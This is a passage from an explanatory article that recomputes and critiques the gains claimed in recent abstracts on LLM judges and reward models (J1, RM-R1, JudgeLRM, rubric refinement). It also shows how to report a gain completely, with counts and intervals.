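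Some papers average ranks instead, which avoids mixing different scales but ignores the size of each gap. A judge that beats another by 0.2 points on three benchmarks and trails it by 10 on a fourth has the better average rank, 1.25 against 1.75, although its average accuracy is more than 2 points lower. Ranks also exaggerate small differences. Among six large models that Whitehouse and colleagues compared on human votes, J1 came second and EvalPlanner last, but they were only 0.7 points apart.

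### Gains claimed in recent abstracts

Claims in four abstracts from 2025 and 2026 show how much these choices matter. Two are from the J1 and *RM-R1* papers. The third is from *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained small judges with reinforcement learning. The fourth is from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which had a language model write a detailed rubric for each question before judging the answers.

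The intervals below are rough, because they ignore both the errors that two judges share and the links between pairs from the same question.

| New judge and baseline | Test | Items | Scores | Gain in points (95% interval) | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with refined rubrics, against GPT-4o without | JudgeBench | 350 pairs | 55.6% to 73.3% | 17.7 (11 to 25) | 40% |
| The same two | PPE, human votes | 10,200 pairs | 67.1% to 73.7% | 6.6 (5 to 8) | 20% |
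| J1 70B, against EvalPlanner 70B | PPE, average of both halves | 22,900 pairs | 67.9% to 69.6% | 1.7 (0.8 to 2.6) | 5% |
| J1 70B, against Llama 70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | JudgeBench, both orders | 350 pairs | 46.0% to 60.0% | 14.0 (7 to 21) | 26% |
| RM-R1 32B, against Skywork-Reward 8B | RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts | 70.1% to 83.9% | 13.8 (10 to 18) | 46% |
| JudgeLRM 7B, against DeepSeek-R1 | PandaLM, raw agreement | 999 pairs | 78.7% to 78.3% | −0.4 (−4 to 3) | −2% |

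Shen and colleagues refine rubrics, starting from a list of yes-or-no criteria and eight sample answers to the question. If more than two samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones. Filters remove overlapping criteria and those that favour a weak chatbot's answers over a strong one's. On JudgeBench, the average list grows from about 7 criteria to 20.

The abstract claims gains of "up to +17.7 points on JudgeBench". This is the largest of four results, from two judges on two benchmarks, and the other three are 7.4, 6.6 and 4.0 points. (For Llama 3.1 405B on JudgeBench, the text gives a gain of 6.6 points, but the scores imply 7.4.) The introduction calls the top result a "17.7% improvement", but the relative gain is 32%.

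The baseline matters even more. The table shows GPT-4o's scores with other rubrics and how far the new method exceeds them.

| Baseline for GPT-4o | JudgeBench | Gain | PPE, human votes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric written from the question alone | 42.9% | 30.4 | 55.2% | 18.5 |
| No rubric | 55.6% | 17.7 | 67.1% | 6.6 |
| Rubric written with sample answers | 66.8% | 6.5 | 64.7% | 9.0 |
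| Chasing the Tail, an earlier method of refining rubrics | 67.6% | 5.7 | 66.4% | 7.3 |

On JudgeBench, a simple rubric written with sample answers accounts for 11.2 points of the 17.7-point gain. The new method beats the best earlier method by 5.7 points, with an interval of about −1 to 12. It also relies on another model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro writes half of the sample answers. When GPT-4o wrote all of them, the new method scored 62.3%, only 6.7 points above GPT-4o with no rubric.

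The result on human votes is less prominent but stronger. On its 10,200 pairs, the new method beats all four baselines by at least 6.6 points, far more than sampling error could explain. The other rubrics lowered GPT-4o's score, so adding a rubric can't by itself account for the gain.

The same abstract reports that training chatbots with these rubrics raised their reward by up to 160%, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubrics. A percentage increase depends on the starting reward. A rise from 0.20 to 0.52 is 160%, and a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 is 20%. On BiGGen Bench, a separate test of chatbot answers, the chatbot with the 160% gain improved by 4.9 points, from 77.9% to 82.8%. The version trained with Chasing the Tail reached 78.6%. The new rubrics still did better, but the 4.2-point difference is much smaller than the reward figures suggest.

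**J1.** According to its abstract, J1 beats all other models of its size, including those distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs). On JudgeBench, its 14-point lead over the distilled 70B model is well beyond sampling error. Untrained Llama 3.3 70B is a tougher baseline, at 48.6%, but J1's 11.4-point lead over it is also well beyond sampling error.

The claim is weaker against EvalPlanner, which was trained on the same data by another method. J1 trails on RewardBench, 93.3% to 93.8%, and its small lead on the human votes in PPE has an uncertainty interval of about −0.6 to 2.0 points. The abstract's claim that J1 also beats OpenAI's o1-mini is true on every benchmark in the paper except JudgeBench, where o1-mini leads by 4.2 points.

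The abstract of the May 2025 version of RM-R1 claims that RM-R1 outperforms much larger models such as Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o "by up to 13.8%". That number matches RM-R1's lead on RM-Bench over Skywork-Reward 8B, a much smaller model. The RM-Bench results include neither Llama 405B nor GPT-4o. On RMB, the third benchmark in the paper, GPT-4o scores 73.8% and the RM-R1 version with that lead scores 69.8%.

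"Up to" therefore refers to the best of three benchmarks, but the gain there is real and large. It comes almost entirely from mathematics and code, where RM-R1 leads Skywork's model by 31.2 and 19.6 points. RM-R1 leads by 4.7 points on chat and trails by 0.3 on safety. The 13.8-point lead is the average across the four subjects, weighted equally. If every prompt counted equally, the lead would be 16.2 points, because mathematics has the most prompts.

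A revised abstract claims "up to 4.9%" instead, a lower figure that is calculated differently. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the best RM-R1 model scores 81.5% and GPT-4o scores 77.7%, a difference of 3.8 points, or 4.9% in relative terms. Readers who saw only the two abstracts would be comparing a gain in points on one benchmark with a relative gain on an average of three.

**JudgeLRM.** Chen and colleagues claim that their 7B judge outperforms DeepSeek-R1 by 2.79% in F1. The printed F1 scores are 75.05 and 72.48, which differ by 2.57 points, or 3.5% in relative terms, so the claim matches neither figure. DeepSeek-R1 is slightly ahead in raw agreement, matching about 786 of 999 labels to the 7B judge's 782.

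The two statistics disagree because the F1 score apparently gives wins, losses and ties equal weight, although only about 10% of the items are ties. A judge can gain several points of F1 from a few dozen verdicts on those items. Chen and colleagues report that JudgeLRM leads on every measure when ties are left out. The evidence from this test suggests that JudgeLRM roughly matches a far larger model, which is a good result for a judge of its size.

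Their claim that the 3B version surpasses GPT-4, by 77.7% to 66.5%, relies on a GPT-4 score they copied from an earlier paper. Huang and colleagues measured 75.8% for GPT-4 on the same test set, which would reduce the lead from 11.2 points to 1.9. The best evidence for the training method comes from within the study, where Qwen2.5-7B reached 73.6% after ordinary supervised training on JudgeLM's data and 78.3% after reinforcement learning on the same data. The gain is 4.7 points (about 1 to 8), or 18% fewer errors.

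Other abstracts give too little information to restate the gain. *J4R* (2026) claims in its abstract that a 7B judge outperforms GPT-4o by 6.7% and the next best small judge by 9%, but the abstract doesn't include the scores. If GPT-4o scored 60%, the new judge would score 66.7% if the gain is in percentage points, or 64.0% if it is relative. The abstract of *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) claims only "superiority" for its judges of answers about images. Readers need the results tables in both papers to compare these judges with others.

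### A sentence that reports a gain completely

A full report of a gain fits in one long sentence. For the invented example, if 63 items are discordant, it could read:

> We tested both judges on 350 pairs with automatically checked labels, each shown once in random order, and ran the earlier judge with its own recommended prompt. The new judge was right on 245 pairs (70.0%) and the earlier judge on 224 (64.0%), a gain of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.4) and 17% fewer errors. Only the new judge was right on 42 pairs, and only the earlier judge was right on 21.

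Readers can calculate any of the five measures from these numbers. A group that reports an average over subsets should also report the weights, and a group that claims a gain of "up to" some amount should also report the smallest gain.

The same form works for J1's lead over EvalPlanner on JudgeBench:

J1 70B and EvalPlanner 70B were trained on the same 22,000 pairs. They were tested on the 350 JudgeBench pairs written by GPT-4o, where a judge was scored as correct on a pair only if it was right in both orders. J1 was correct on 210 pairs (60.0%) and EvalPlanner on 198 (56.6%). J1's gain was 3.4 percentage points (95% interval about −4 to 11), and it made 8% fewer errors (140 instead of 152).

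Whitehouse and colleagues chose their final model by its RewardBench score, so selection on JudgeBench didn't inflate this gain. The claim still needs the two counts of discordant pairs, which are the pairs that only one of the two judges got right. A lead of 12 verdicts is significant by McNemar's test only if there are about 36 such pairs or fewer, roughly a tenth of the set.
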